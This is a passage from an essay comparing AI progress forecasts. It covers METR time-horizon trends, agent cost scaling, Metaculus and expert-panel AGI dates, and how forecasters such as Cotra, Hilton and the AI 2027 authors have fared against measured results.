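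Ord also suspects that agents' costs are rising faster than the length of their tasks, but falling prices could offset this. Suppose a person costs $100 an hour, an agent does a one-hour task for $10, and the agent's cost rises with the length of the task to the power 1.5. The agent would then be cheaper than a person on tasks of up to 100 hours. If the price of AI fell fivefold, it would be cheaper on tasks of up to 2,500 hours. A single year of the price falls that Epoch AI describes could therefore outweigh the rise in costs over several doublings of task length.

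The rapid growth of METR's time horizon in 2026 is only weak evidence against Ord's forecast. He said that horizons might keep rising because of greater spending on reasoning, since the measure doesn't penalise high costs. His forecast would be wrong if horizons still doubled every four months through 2027 without a large increase in the cost per hour of human work replaced.

### What current forecasts assume

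Published forecasts use different milestones, so their dates are hard to compare. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record of prediction). It defined AGI as AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median panellist gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree such AI existed before 2100. Metaculus, a website that combines public forecasts, asks about two less specific milestones. Its dates below are from late July 2026.

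| Forecast | Milestone | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus | "Weakly general AI" | August 2028 |
| Kokotajlo, superexponential trend | Automated Coder | 2029 |
| Metaculus | First general AI system | October 2032 |
| Kokotajlo, straight trend | Automated Coder | 2034 |
| Institute's superforecasters | AGI, if it arrives before 2100 | 2047 |
| Institute's experts | AGI, if it arrives before 2100 | 2050 |

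Kokotajlo's dates come from the December 2025 model. In April 2026, AI Futures put the current doubling time at 4 to 4.5 months, which brings both dates closer.

*Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines* deals with new abilities most directly. It counts planning, dividing up work and correcting mistakes among the skills that matter most in long tasks. But its model uses one difficulty parameter for all of them, so it can't show what would happen if one skill arrived suddenly or not at all. The median dates from Metaculus and the Institute combine many people's reasons and don't show how much weight anyone gave to a new ability.

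Doubting a bend isn't enough to explain a date as late as 2050. If the horizon is now 40 hours and doubles only every seven months, it would pass a million working years in about 15 years. Someone who expects AGI in 2050 must think that the trend will slow down a great deal, or that METR's horizons say little about real jobs. *The “Length” of “Horizons”* takes the second view. It compares forecasting transformative AI from simple computer tasks to predicting the first Moon landing from records of early canoes. This objection applies whether the trend stays straight or bends.

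Some of the best-known sceptics think new abilities matter more than most optimists do. LeCun expects human-level AI to need a different design, and in 2025 Karpathy said AGI was a decade away and named several missing abilities. Both doubted that the existing trend would lead to AGI without new discoveries. If such a discovery came early, they would have more reason to shorten their forecasts than someone who already expects the trend to continue.

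### The doubters' record

People who forecast slow AI progress have greatly underestimated it several times. In 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute said recent benchmark results suggested that its median expert was substantially underestimating progress. A commenter recalled that experts had expected FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, to last about three years even against people working with AI, yet by the corrected scores GPT-5 solved most of it within nine months.

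Hilton's record in mathematics is similar. In 2025 he expected vastly superhuman mathematical AI in four to eight years. In 2026 he wrote that he had, if anything, underestimated the pace, and that AI would probably be superhuman at proving theorems before 2030. He had seen rapid progress before. GSM8K, a test of school mathematics that he helped develop in 2021, was nearly useless for comparing leading models by the end of 2023.

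On her blog, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra, for example, raised her median forecast for the longest time horizon at the end of 2026 from 24 hours to more than 100 hours after seeing the results for Claude Opus 4.6. Of the 19 software tasks in METR's suite that would take people more than eight hours, the model solved 14 at least some of the time and four reliably. Cotra also went back to her earlier estimate of a 10% chance that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of the year, which other forecasters had persuaded her was a little high.

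Her first forecast was too low mainly because she gave too much weight to the long-run slope. When she made it, the leading model had a horizon of about five hours. A straight line with four-month doublings would have reached nearly 50 hours by the end of the year, without any upward curve. If Astra's horizon was 40 hours in September, the same doubling time would take it to about 80 hours by December, so her revised figure may turn out slightly too high.

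Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* describes a comparison with data from 2020 to 2025, which found that Cotra's Biological Anchors report also underestimated the yearly growth in effective compute. That error made her timeline too slow, but it doesn't undermine the sparse-feedback argument. Under that argument, faster compute growth would make the trend steeper but still straight.

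These errors are a good reason to distrust forecasts that assume a return to the old seven-month doubling time. They are much weaker evidence for a superexponential trend, because forecasts that assumed a faster straight trend would have avoided most of them.

### *AI 2027*'s record

The original *AI 2027* forecasters' median dates for a superhuman coder are all still in the future. In the full 2025 model, the medians were October 2027, December 2028 and January 2032, although the most likely year was 2027. The forecast growth in time horizons can already be checked. The table starts with Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 60-minute horizon in February 2025 and applies the forecast's simplest calculation, in which the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

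| Path | February 2026 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling every 7 months | 3.3 hours | 6.6 hours |
| Doubling every 4 months | 8 hours | 27 hours |
| *AI 2027*'s curve | 7.7 hours | 37 hours |
| Measured or reported | about 12 hours | about 40 hours |

The forecast has done well on this measure, much better than the long-run trend. But the calculation originally used 80% horizons, and the 40-hour figure is third-hand and comes from a different set of tasks. METR's most cautious analysis also put Opus 4.6 at 5 hours 20 minutes, below the curve's 7.7 hours. A straight trend with a doubling time of 3.6 months would also reach 39 hours in September, so the forecast's match with the 40-hour figure doesn't show the trend is curving.

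A superhuman coder could also arrive later than *AI 2027* predicts, even though the horizon is on pace with its forecast. In September, OpenAI reported that humans still intervened in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks its agents completed successfully. Lifland wasn't sure how well METR's tasks represented a few months of real work, so he had allowed for a large gap between the two. His range for the horizon that a superhuman coder would need extended to 1,200 years on METR's scale.
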